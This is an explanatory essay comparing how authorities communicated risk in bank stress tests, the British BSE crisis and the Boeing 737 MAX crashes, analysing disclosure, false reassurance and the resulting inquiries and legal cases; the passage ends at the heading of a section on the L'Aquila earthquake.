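The American projections were much harsher. The Federal Reserve assumed that banks would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, more than American commercial banks had lost in any two years since 1921, including the Depression. CEBS assumed losses of 4.4% on company loans and 2.1% on retail loans. Some of that gap was reasonable, because American banks held more credit-card debt and riskier mortgages. The American shortfall was about 9% of the tested banks' Tier 1 capital, even after the deductions. By the same rough calculation, the shortfall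 in each European test was about 0.25%, using core Tier 1 for 2011.

The European tests also left out the event that worried investors most, a government defaulting on its debt. In 2010 CEBS marked down Greek bonds by 23.1%, but only those in banks' trading books, and it excluded defaults. In 2011 the European Banking Authority asked banks to assume a 36% chance of default on the lowest-rated bonds and a 40% loss if it happened, an expected loss of about 15%. It said the scenario was in line with the European Union's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting, a policy that a harsher assumption would have contradicted. Six days after the results came out, euro-area leaders backed a plan that would cost private holders of Greek bonds an estimated 21%.

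The American authorities also had a backstop, money promised in advance in case a bank fell short. The Treasury published the terms of its Capital Assistance Program on 25 February 2009, before the banks had submitted their projections. American Banker's *Treasury Unveils Stress Tests for Extreme Slump* reported that a bank needing capital would have six months to raise it privately or take it from the government. Supervisors could therefore announce a $33.9 billion shortfall at Bank of America without leaving its creditors to wonder who would cover it. In Europe, the backstop depended on each country's government. Ireland had guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008, and by late 2010 investors doubted that it could afford the guarantee.

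Economic recovery could explain much of the general rise in confidence after the American test. Share prices had reached their low in early March, two months before the results, and the recession ended in June. But recovery does not explain why investors marked down the banks with larger gaps. Europe's economy was also recovering when CEBS published its results in July 2010, and the recovery did not make its test convincing.

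Alternatively, government support may already have made the test unimportant. The Treasury held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks, and a creditor who expected a bailout had little reason to care about a bank's losses. Share prices can't be used to test this, because shareholders stood to lose from a large gap even if the government protected every creditor. But support alone was not enough in Europe, where the banks tested in 2010 had received about €170 billion of government capital. The backstop probably mattered most, partly because it made harsh results safe to publish, but the separate effects are impossible to measure with only three tests to compare.

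### When a supervisor should publish

Before the American results came out, some people feared that bad news would cause a bank run. Hennessey (2009), in *Should bank stress test results be public*, favoured publishing them anyway because he thought a panic was possible but much less likely than a better-informed market.

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, describe the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure. Investors can use the results to charge risky banks more for funds, which gives managers a reason to be careful, and outsiders can use them to hold supervisors to account. But managers may choose loans that do well in the test over loans that are good for the bank, and traders may do less research of their own, so that supervisors learn less from market prices.

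Public information can also carry too much weight. In a bank run, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model, each creditor cares what the others will do, and a published result is something that all of them have seen. Goldstein and Sapra use a model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which the weight a creditor gives to private information is

$$\kappa = \frac{\beta(1-r)}{\beta(1-r)+\alpha}$$

Here β is the precision of the private information, α is the precision of the public information, and *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the creditor wants to act like everyone else. If the two kinds of information are equally precise, a creditor who ignores other people (*r* = 0) gives each a weight of one half, but a creditor with *r* = 0.5 gives the private information a weight of only one third. An imprecise stress test can therefore do damage, because creditors who want to act alike give it more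 weight than its precision justifies.

Lenders in Argentina behaved similarly in 1998, when a public credit registry announced that it would start covering small borrowers. Lenders who already had bad information about a borrower learned nothing new, but they cut their lending once they knew that other lenders would see the same information.

Publishing stress test results can also stop banks from insuring one another. Goldstein and Leitner (2018) analyse this problem in *Stress tests and information disclosure*. In a simplified version of the problem, ten banks will each need $100 next year. Five will have $130 and five will have $90, but nobody knows which. If they agree now to pool their money, each will have $110 and all will survive. If a supervisor names the weak banks first, the strong ones will refuse to share and the weak ones will fail.

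Suppose that in worse times the weak banks will have only $60 each. The average across all ten banks is then $95, so sharing among all of them saves none. If the supervisor names two of the weak banks, the other eight can share and have about $104 each. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner concluded that a supervisor should publish nothing in normal times and part of the results in bad times.

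*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) argues that a government with strong finances can reveal more about its banks, because it can guarantee deposits if a run begins. In the paper's model, investors cannot tell good banks from bad and so hesitate to fund either. Revealing which banks are weak gets money flowing to the good ones but may start runs on the rest. A government with weak finances has to withhold that information and subsidise lending instead. The stronger government may even spend less on average, since its guarantee is often unnecessary. The contrast between the American and European tests helped motivate the model, so it is not independent evidence for it. The model is also consistent with the European Central Bank's tougher review in 2014, which came after Europe had set up common backstops.

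Economists still disagree about how much detail to release. Goldstein and Sapra generally prefer totals for the whole industry. If supervisors publish bad news about a single bank, they should announce a credible remedy with it, as US supervisors did in 2009. In *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argue that disclosure is the main point of a stress test and that anything less than full transparency risks instability. Economists also disagree about whether supervisors should disclose their models. Goldstein and Sapra would keep part of them secret so that banks cannot prepare for the test, but *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017) shows that secrecy can also discourage banks from making worthwhile investments.

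### What a pass means in numbers

A pass means that the bank should have enough capital if the economy does no worse than the scenario. To judge the danger, a reader also needs to know how likely a worse economy is, and only the American supervisors gave figures for this. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve used past forecasting errors to estimate a roughly 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in its scenario. Surveys of forecasters implied about a 15% chance of growth and unemployment at least as bad as the scenario assumed. CEBS described its own scenario only as "not very likely to materialise".

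Even the American figures give only the chance of a worse recession. A bank that passed could also run short of capital in a milder one if the loss projections were too low. If the chance of a worse recession is 15% and the chance of a serious error in the projections is another 10%, the overall risk of a shortfall could be as high as 25%. The supervisors gave no figure for the chance of such errors, which were the main problem in Ireland.

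The American adverse scenario was at least specific enough to check. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and the actual averages were 9.3% and 9.6%. Before publishing the results, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the scenario had become more likely since February, but it did not give a new probability.

The EBA had also published each bank's government bond holdings, so investors who thought its assumptions about Greece were too optimistic could recalculate the results with their own. In December 2011 the EBA did a similar calculation. It valued government bonds at market prices, raised the capital ratio required to pass to 9%, and found a capital shortfall of about €115 billion.

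## The British government on beef and BSE, 1988 to 1996

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle that vets first identified in Britain in 1986. Cattle caught it from feed containing meat and bone meal made from other cattle, and an infected animal usually seemed healthy for about five years. The most widely accepted cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins of the same kind misfold. People can catch the disease by eating infected tissue. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (variant CJD), often begins with depression or anxiety, progresses to loss of coordination and dementia, and kills most patients in little more than a year.

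Until 1996 nobody had shown that BSE could infect people, and ministers told the public that beef was safe. They relied heavily on a 1989 report by four scientists that was more cautious than the ministers' assurances.

### The Southwood report

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes an early assessment that there was no evidence people could be infected, "but we cannot say there is no risk". The quotation comes from the papers of the later public inquiry. In June 1988 a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, began to study the question.

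In February 1989, the scientists on the Southwood Working Party reported that they thought the risk of transmission to humans was remote and that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. In the next sentence they warned that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". They added that complete reassurance might have to wait a decade or more, because diseases of this type take so long to appear in people.

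The warning matters because a decision about precautions depends on both the chance of harm and its size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 1 in 50 chance that BSE could infect people, and that it would kill 10,000 if it could. The expected toll would be 200 deaths, enough to justify substantial precautions in slaughterhouses. Someone who heard only "most unlikely" would learn that the chance was low but not how many people could die.

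The scientists' optimism rested mainly on scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. Scrapie had been in Britain for more than 200 years, and there was no evidence that anyone had caught it. If BSE was scrapie that had spread to cattle, it would probably not infect people either. But nobody had established that BSE came from scrapie, and crossing into a new species can change which other species a prion can infect.

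The report also forecast that BSE would affect 17,000 to 20,000 cattle in all, which anyone could check within a few years. Vets had confirmed more than 20,000 cases by the end of 1990, and the eventual total was above 180,000. The error showed how little anyone understood the disease, though not that people were in danger. To detect any effect on people, the working party proposed monitoring CJD for changes in its pattern, and a surveillance unit in Edinburgh began doing so in 1990. An unusual run of cases would be a sign that the reassuring judgment was wrong.

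### From "most unlikely" to "safe"

Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, told Parliament on 16 February 1989 that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans". In another answer that day, he said he had just received the Southwood report (Hansard, 16 February 1989). His statement about transmission was true but gave people almost no reason to feel safe. Kuru, a prion disease that spread in Papua New Guinea when people ate their dead at funerals, can take decades to appear. Few people in Britain could have eaten infected beef more than about ten years earlier, so there might well have been no human cases yet even if thousands were already infected.

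John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, summarised the report quite fairly. In Hansard for 10 March 1989, he called the risk "remote" and said the implications would be "serious" if the working party proved wrong. An answer to Lord Fanshawe in the House of Lords, also in Hansard, has the same wording. So far, the government had dropped only the word "extremely" from the report's warning.

Thompson left out the rest of the warning in April, when Ron Davies, a Labour MP, asked about the hazard from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. These cattle were the main gap in the precautions, because farmers had to hand over visibly sick animals but nobody could identify the infected ones that looked well. Thompson's one-sentence reply, in Hansard for 4 April 1989, was that the Southwood report had concluded that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health.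 In *Transmission dynamics and epidemiology of BSE in British cattle* (1996), Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated that more than 700,000 infected animals had gone into human food by the end of 1995.

On 13 June 1989 MacGregor announced a further step, a ban on the use of cattle brain, spinal cord and certain other organs in human food. According to Hansard, he presented it as "a matter of extreme prudence" against a risk that the experts regarded as remote. He used "extreme" to describe the government's caution, whereas the scientists had used "extremely" in February to describe the possible harm. The ban went well beyond the recommendation of the working party, which had asked only that manufacturers keep such offal out of baby food, and it probably did more than any other measure before 1996 to protect people who ate beef.

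In May 1990 vets reported that a Siamese cat had died of a spongiform encephalopathy. Cats had not been known to get such diseases, although sheep had had scrapie for two centuries, so the case was evidence against the analogy with scrapie on which the Southwood judgment depended. Some education authorities took beef off school menus. On 16 May John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor, offered a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of press photographers and ate one himself. The same day Sir Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, announced that everyone could safely eat British beef, including children and hospital patients.

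Gummer's gesture was some evidence that he believed what he was saying, since few people would knowingly risk their own child. But it provided no evidence about the safety of beef, because a child infected that day would have shown no symptoms for years, and any one burger was very unlikely to infect her even on pessimistic assumptions.

Calling beef "safe" could mean that BSE does not infect people, or that it might but slaughterhouses remove the parts of the animal that carry most of the infection. The second claim was much easier to defend, but it was true only if slaughterhouses removed those parts properly. Officials seldom made clear which they meant, and a shopper in 1990 would naturally have understood the first. In December 1995 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told a television interviewer that there was "no conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale.

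### How reassurance weakened the precautions

The offal ban depended on thousands of slaughterhouse workers and meat inspectors. Removing a spinal cord cleanly takes time, and a fragment left in the backbone could get into mechanically recovered meat, a paste that machines strip from bones, used in cheap burgers and pies. An inspector who thought the fragment might kill someone would presumably stop the line, but inspectors heard the same public statements as everyone else, and the minister had presented the ban as extreme prudence.

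Government vets made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses in 1995 and found failings in the handling of banned offal at nearly half of them. That autumn, weeks before Dorrell's interview, they also found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat. In December the government stopped the use of cattle backbones for mechanically recovered meat.

The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000 that the government had not communicated the possible risk to humans either to the public or to the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. It also found that the widespread belief that BSE did not threaten human life had made enforcement less rigorous. The reassurance thus made beef more dangerous by discouraging the work needed to make it safe, whereas calming the public during a bank run makes the bank safer.

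It is hard to say how much harm this did. The inquiry had testimony and inspection records, but no comparison group of slaughterhouses that had been told plainly about the danger. Local councils had enforced the rules until April 1995, some more strictly than others, and uneven enforcement alone would have produced lapses.

The ban on feeding cattle remains to cattle took effect on 18 July 1988, but more than 40,000 animals born after it still developed BSE. Some farmers and merchants used up old stocks of feed, and mills that also made pig and poultry feed let traces of meat and bone meal get into cattle feed. Officials had assumed that such traces were harmless, until experiments showed that a gram of infected brain was enough to infect a cow. Franker public statements would not have corrected that mistake about the disease, although they might have led farmers to take the danger more seriously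 and throw their old stocks away.

### The announcement of March 1996 and the death toll

By March 1996 the Edinburgh unit had identified ten people with an unfamiliar form of CJD, the kind of change it had been set up to look for. All of them were under 42, whereas ordinary CJD mostly affects people in their sixties. The government's scientific advisers concluded that exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban was the most likely explanation. Dorrell announced this to the House of Commons on 20 March. Within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef, and the government went on to slaughter millions of older cattle to keep them out of the food supply.

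Variant CJD had killed 178 people in the United Kingdom by 10 February 2025 (National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit, 2025). Doctors had confirmed the diagnosis in 123 of them by examining brain tissue and considered it probable in the other 55. No known patient was still alive. Classical BSE still occurs occasionally in cattle, as it did in a cow in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland (Case, 2026).

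The death toll makes the original judgment harder to assess. Britain had about 57 million people in 1989, so 178 deaths is roughly 1 in 320,000. "Remote" was wrong as an answer to whether BSE could infect people, but it was a fairly accurate description of the danger to one person who ate beef. Nobody knew this in 1989. Even in 2000, with several years of human cases to work from, Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated in *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain* that the eventual toll could be as high as 136,000. The actual toll also reflects the offal ban, which kept much of the infected tissue out of food even when slaughterhouses applied it badly. A few more cases may yet appear, because some people could incubate the disease for decades.

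The Southwood report made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be partly wrong, and it stated what would follow if that judgment was wrong. "No conceivable risk" was a false reassurance because the evidence available in 1995 did not support it.

### What the Phillips Inquiry found about motive

The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to humans was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. Nick Brown, by then the agriculture minister, read the key conclusions to the Commons on 26 October 2000 (Hansard, 2000).

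The statements were sincere but inaccurate. The Independent reported Phillips's view that constant reassurance had misled the public, and quoted a passage on how officials could formally accept a risk but dismiss it in practice: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". These officials had approved precautions against a danger to human life, so they did not think it impossible. But they seem to have treated a small chance as zero in their statements and in their checks on slaughterhouses.

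The inquiry found that a "consuming fear of provoking an irrational public scare" lay behind the reassurance. The government shared this fear with its advisory committees and the meat industry's marketing body. Research on disasters suggests that the public panics much less often than officials expect. Scientific advisers had repeatedly softened their assessments to avoid causing a scare. The inquiry told future committees not to do this, because a minister who softens an already softened assessment may not know how far it has moved from the scientists' original view.

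The evidence on the beef trade's influence is more divided. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and much of food safety. In the first half of 1987 it restricted what its vets could tell others about the new disease, partly out of concern for exports. Yet the inquiry concluded that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers at the expense of consumers. Southwood, however, judged in *'Too secret...too late'* that the ministry had been inclined to be lenient with industry, and he blamed this for too much secrecy, a late start and "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice".

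These views can be reconciled. Even without a policy of favouring farmers, a ministry's officials may hear from farmers every day and from worried parents hardly ever. Southwood was also defending his own report, which critics had blamed for the complacency, so he had some reason to blame its readers. But the parliamentary record supports his account of the wording.

### The case for the government

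Ministers had done a great deal to control BSE by the time they were calling beef safe. MacGregor banned the suspect feed before the working party had recommended anything. The government destroyed visibly sick cattle from August 1988, and its offal ban went further than its scientists had asked for. The inquiry found that most of those responsible for the response deserved credit, and that the measures were sensible, though sometimes late and badly enforced.

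The evidence of danger to people was also thin. For most of the period, nobody could link any human cases to BSE, and a government that frightened people away from beef needlessly would have ruined farmers. The European Environment Agency describes a range of possible responses in 1988, from eradicating the disease and its source to doing very little, with the safest options costing the most. Someone who thought the risk to humans was remote could reasonably have chosen a response between these extremes.

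This is a good defence of the government's actions but a weaker one of its public statements. Ministers could have repeated Southwood's warning at no cost to the farming budget, and explained that the offal rules mattered because the experts might be wrong. Some shoppers would have given up beef and farmers would have lost money, but farmers suffered those losses anyway in 1996, when the news was much worse and people had stopped believing the ministry.

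### The Food Standards Agency and public trust

Parliament took responsibility for food safety away from the agriculture ministry in the Food Standards Act 1999, before Phillips reported. The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 with a duty to protect consumers but no duty to promote farming. The Act lets the agency publish its advice to ministers, so the public can compare that advice with what ministers say. It also requires the agency to aim to make its decisions, and the information behind them, available for people to judge. But the Southwood report was already public when Thompson gave his answer in April 1989, so publishing its warning was not enough without someone to keep repeating it.

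Phillips recommended openness about uncertainty as well as facts, and thought the public would respond rationally. Experiments on stating uncertainty have since given this view some support. His advice was slow to spread. During the 2001 epidemic of foot-and-mouth, another livestock disease, inquiry member Malcolm Ferguson-Smith complained that the officials in charge had overlooked the inquiry's lessons. Just Food reported that he feared the report would become a "£26m doorstop".

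The evidence that trust recovered is patchy. A House of Lords committee wrote in *Science and Society* (2000) that BSE had badly shaken public confidence in scientific advice to government. An article in Just Food the following year credited the new agency with giving the independent advice that had been missing, but that tells us little about whether people believed it. In the agency's Food and You 2 surveys, which began in 2020, about three-quarters of people who knew something about the agency said they trusted it to do its job. But nobody asked the same question about the agriculture ministry before 1996, so the surveys cannot show how much trust BSE destroyed or how much came back. Beef sales recovered within a few years, though people may have gone back to beef because it was cheap or because they had stopped thinking about BSE.

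## Boeing and the aviation regulator on the 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put figures on the danger from a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, whereas the Southwood working party never put a probability on the danger from beef. In December 2018, after one crash had killed 189 people, the FAA estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It did not publish the estimate, and airlines kept flying the aircraft until a second crash killed another 157 people.

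### From the first crash to the grounding

The 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner that dates from 1967, entered service in May 2017. It tended to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if it failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and the pilots' training.

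On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. On 7 November, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots what to do if runaway trim forced the nose down. On 27 November, Boeing assured passengers in a press release that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

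Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, records the FAA's public statements over the next three days. On 11 March the agency told other countries' regulators that the aircraft could keep flying. It noted that outsiders were comparing this crash with the earlier one, but said it had no data from which to draw conclusions. By 12 March China, Britain, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the agency's review "shows no systemic performance issues and provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded it on the afternoon of 13 March.

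### What Boeing knew when it called the aircraft safe

Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog, uses the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe how Boeing wrote the November press release. Earlier that month, Boeing's Safety Review Board had decided that repeated MCAS activation was an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing. A crew would have a lot to do and perhaps very little time before the aircraft became unrecoverable. Boeing's engineers concluded that the company should redesign MCAS but that the fleet could keep flying in the meantime.

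Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, learned of the board's conclusion in mid-November, as his staff began drafting a press release. Some drafts mentioned that Boeing was working with the FAA to speed up a software update. By 20 November the share price had fallen more than 11%, and Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was spending too much time on defence and needed to "start playing some offense". He suggested removing the mention of the update. In the final version, Boeing did not mention MCAS, and it picked out facts from the accident investigation that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. The shares rose 4.8% after the release came out.

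On the same day, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. They told the pilots that changes to MCAS would be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish", according to the House Transportation Committee. Boeing discussed the redesign in this closed meeting but left it out of its public statement that day.

In Boeing's defence, the FAA had also concluded that the aircraft could fly while Boeing worked on the software, although it wanted the work done much sooner. Muilenburg may well have thought the danger was small. But "safe enough to fly until we change the software" is a weaker claim than "as safe as any airplane", and he knew of a specific finding by his own safety board that supported only the weaker claim. The Fed, by contrast, had poor data on the mortgages that Bernanke failed to mention.

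### Checking the FAA's estimate

The FAA finished its analysis on 3 December. Its method essentially multiplies the expected number of faults by the share of crews who fail to deal with them. The main inputs, according to the House Transportation Committee, were an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a 30-year life, and one crew in 100 failing to react properly. The FAA estimated more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths, including some people on the ground. It had already allowed for its emergency directive in this estimate, and it expected Boeing to have a permanent fix by July 2019.

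The length of the fleet's life is less certain than the committee's account suggests. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, which reprints reporting by the Wall Street Journal, puts it at 30 to 45 years. If 15 crashes fall at random over 45 years, the chance of at least one in any five months is

$$1 - e^{-15 \times 5/(45 \times 12)} \approx 13\%$$

With a life of 30 years, it is 19%. Both figures are too high for the winter of 2018 because they are based on crashes being spread evenly over time, and the fleet was still less than a tenth of its planned size.

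A fairer calculation counts aircraft-years, that is, one aircraft flying for one year. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the fleet completes 144,000 aircraft-years, or 9,600 for each crash. Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two accidents, which brought the fleet to 387, so it averaged about 313. Over five months that is roughly 130 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash comes to about 1.4%. (With a 45-year life it would be about 0.9%.)

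This small number depends heavily on the assumption about crews, which had poor evidence behind it. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected 99 crews in 100 to react successfully within 10 seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had described the result as "catastrophic". The House committee found no evidence that Boeing ever told the FAA about this test. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, so one of the first two crews known to have faced it had failed. Two cases are very few, and neither crew had read the directive, but they hardly suggest a failure rate of 1%.

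The table shows how much this input matters when the FAA's other assumptions and a 30-year life are held fixed. The last column is also based on the assumption that Boeing kept delivering about 30 aircraft a month until July.

| Crews who fail to react properly | Fatal crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash in the five months between the accidents | Chance of a crash from December 2018 to the July fix |
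|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's figure) | 15 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 13% | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 49% | 69% |

An FAA spokesman defended the estimate to the Wall Street Journal, saying that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach. That may be true in general, but the assumption that 99% of crews would cope was not conservative. At a hearing in December 2019, Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA after the grounding, cited the emergency directive to defend the decision to let the aircraft fly, Aerospace America reported. But the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes already accounted for the directive's benefit.

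A better defence is that the FAA never intended to accept 15 crashes, which was the estimate if nobody ever changed the software. It chose to accept the risk in the last column, about 2% on its own assumptions. News reports that the FAA had "predicted 15 crashes" made its choice look worse than it was.

Congress later ordered a review of the FAA's risk assessment method, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. The National Academies panel that carried it out made 13 recommendations in 2022. The Columbian reported that the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel, even though that case had prompted the review.

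### What an honest statement would have said

In December 2018 the FAA could have published a statement like this: "One failed sensor can make software on the 737 MAX push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing is rewriting the software and should finish by July. Until then, there is about a 2% chance of another fatal crash somewhere in the world if 99 in 100 crews react correctly within ten seconds. Nobody has tested whether ordinary airline crews are that reliable. If only 90 in 100 react correctly in that time, the chance is about 20%."

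Such a statement would have included most of what reassurances usually lack: an event, a period, a probability and the evidence. Boeing or the FAA could also have tested it without waiting for a crash, by putting a few dozen airline crews through the fault in a simulator without warning and counting how many recovered in time. If even three or four had failed, the 1% figure would have been in serious doubt.

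On the FAA's assumptions, the fault added less than a 1 in 9 million chance of a crash to any one flight, since an airliner of this size makes more than 1,000 flights a year. A passenger who knew this could reasonably have flown anyway. But the FAA was responsible for the whole fleet, and the same assumptions gave the fleet about a 1 in 40 chance of a crash before the summer that would kill nearly 200 people. Airlines and foreign regulators might have decided differently if they had seen that figure.

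The statements of March 2019 are harder to defend. By then there had been a second crash, which was about nine times as likely if one crew in ten failed as if one in a hundred did. The FAA did not yet know that MCAS was involved, which was a fair reason for caution about the cause. But Elwell's statement that there were "no systemic performance issues" went beyond caution. The FAA told Congress in written answers that it had decided as early as the November directive that Boeing would have to change the design of MCAS (printed with the record of the December hearing, House Transportation Committee, 2020). If the FAA had already decided that every aircraft of the type needed a redesign, it knew of a systemic problem. Elwell may have meant only that airlines' performance data showed nothing unusual, but few passengers would have understood him that way.

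This reassurance was false on the evidence the FAA held. It is unclear whether Elwell knew that. The House committee could not find out which senior officials had seen the December estimate, and the FAA refused to hand over its internal messages about it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019, he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

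### How the FAA relied on Boeing

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised the arrangement. The FAA objected to comparing these numbers in its answers to Congress, saying that its staff oversaw Boeing's system of approvals while Boeing trained and managed the individuals. Delegation is a reasonable way to use scarce experts if the company passes on bad news to the regulator, but Boeing's employees did not always do so.

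Boeing wanted the FAA to require only a short computer course for pilots moving from the older 737, because that would save airlines money on simulator training. It had guaranteed some customers that the short course would be enough. Two Boeing employees told the FAA that MCAS could operate only at high speed, in conditions an airline pilot was unlikely ever to meet. The FAA provisionally agreed to the short course and to leaving MCAS out of the manuals. Boeing then extended MCAS to lower speeds that airliners reach routinely. The two employees knew that the FAA's approval depended on Boeing making no significant changes, but they did not report this one when they learned of it. One of them admitted in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

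The FAA continued to rely on Boeing after the first crash. On 17 December 2018 Boeing gave the FAA its own review of how MCAS had won approval. Boeing had found several gaps in the analysis, including one concerning the failure of a single sensor, but no violation of the rules. FAA staff reached the same conclusion in a draft report in February. A Boeing safety engineer also observed all three meetings where the FAA presented its risk analysis to its review board. The first was on 28 November, the day after the press release. Boeing therefore could have learned of the estimate months before the second crash, and it did not withdraw its assurance.

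Even the grounding depended partly on Boeing. On 13 March a Boeing vice-president, Elizabeth Pasztor, called Bahrami, and her team showed him new evidence that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part in the Ethiopian wreckage was in the position that allows MCAS to operate. Bahrami immediately told Elwell that they needed to ground the fleet. Boeing deserves credit for handing over this evidence, but the foreign regulators who had already acted did not wait for it. They wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe before they would let flights continue, whereas the FAA would not stop flights without evidence of danger. When the company holds most of the evidence, the FAA's rule lets an aircraft whose safety is in doubt keep flying for longer.

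The House committee blamed "regulatory capture", meaning the FAA had come to serve the company it oversaw. It noted that Bahrami had spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing. But he was there for most of the MAX's certification, so he had no part in approving it. A shortage of information explains most of the FAA's mistakes before the first crash, but not the decision to keep quiet about the December estimate, which the agency had produced itself.

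### When a general safety claim counts as misleading

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle charges that they had misled investors (SEC (2022)). The charges covered the November press release and Muilenburg's statement to analysts and reporters in April 2019 that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through certification. By then he had seen the employee's chat message, and an internal review had found that Boeing could not document why it had removed MCAS from the manuals.

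The SEC argued that Boeing misled people when it called the 737 MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." Boeing was responding to public doubts about a particular system, but it left out that its own board had just found a safety problem in that system. The SEC did not try to prove that some other airliner was safer. The phrase sounds too vague to be false, and companies often defend such phrases in court by arguing that no sensible investor would rely on them.

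The SEC also had to show that a reasonable investor would have thought the missing facts important, and that Boeing and Muilenburg had failed to take reasonable care. It did not have to show that either meant to deceive, because it used Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which require only negligence. These provisions apply to any company that sells securities, including AI developers. Boeing sold bonds several times in 2019 without correcting its earlier statements.

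Boeing and Muilenburg settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested this reasoning. The penalties went to investors rather than to the families of the dead. In March 2026 the SEC's *Order Directing Disbursement of Fair Fund* (2026) released $218.2 million to investors who had lost money. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed a ruling that had let shareholders sue as a group in a separate lawsuit over the safety of the MAX, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

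### The criminal case

The criminal case concerned what Boeing told the FAA before the crashes, not what it told the public afterwards. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) sets out most of the case's history. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because the two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS, and on the same day filed an agreement to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge as part of a $2.5 billion settlement. According to the Justice Department, Boeing still pleaded not guilty when the families' lawyers succeeded in bringing it before a judge in January 2023. In 2022 a jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 and the only individual charged.

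In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, according to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) by a lawyer for the families. That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms in December 2024.

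In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. The company promised to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He thought the agreement did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe, but concluded that he could not refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and declined to rehear it in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The department can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

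## Italian officials on the L'Aquila earthquakes, 2009

The FAA estimated the danger from the 737 MAX but did not disclose the estimate. Before the earthquake in L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy, officials gave no figure for the danger, and a senior official told residents there was none. The earthquake struck on 6 April 2009 and killed 309 people. A court convicted seven men of manslaughter for their part in the reassurance, and an appeal court later acquitted all but one.

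### The week before the earthquake

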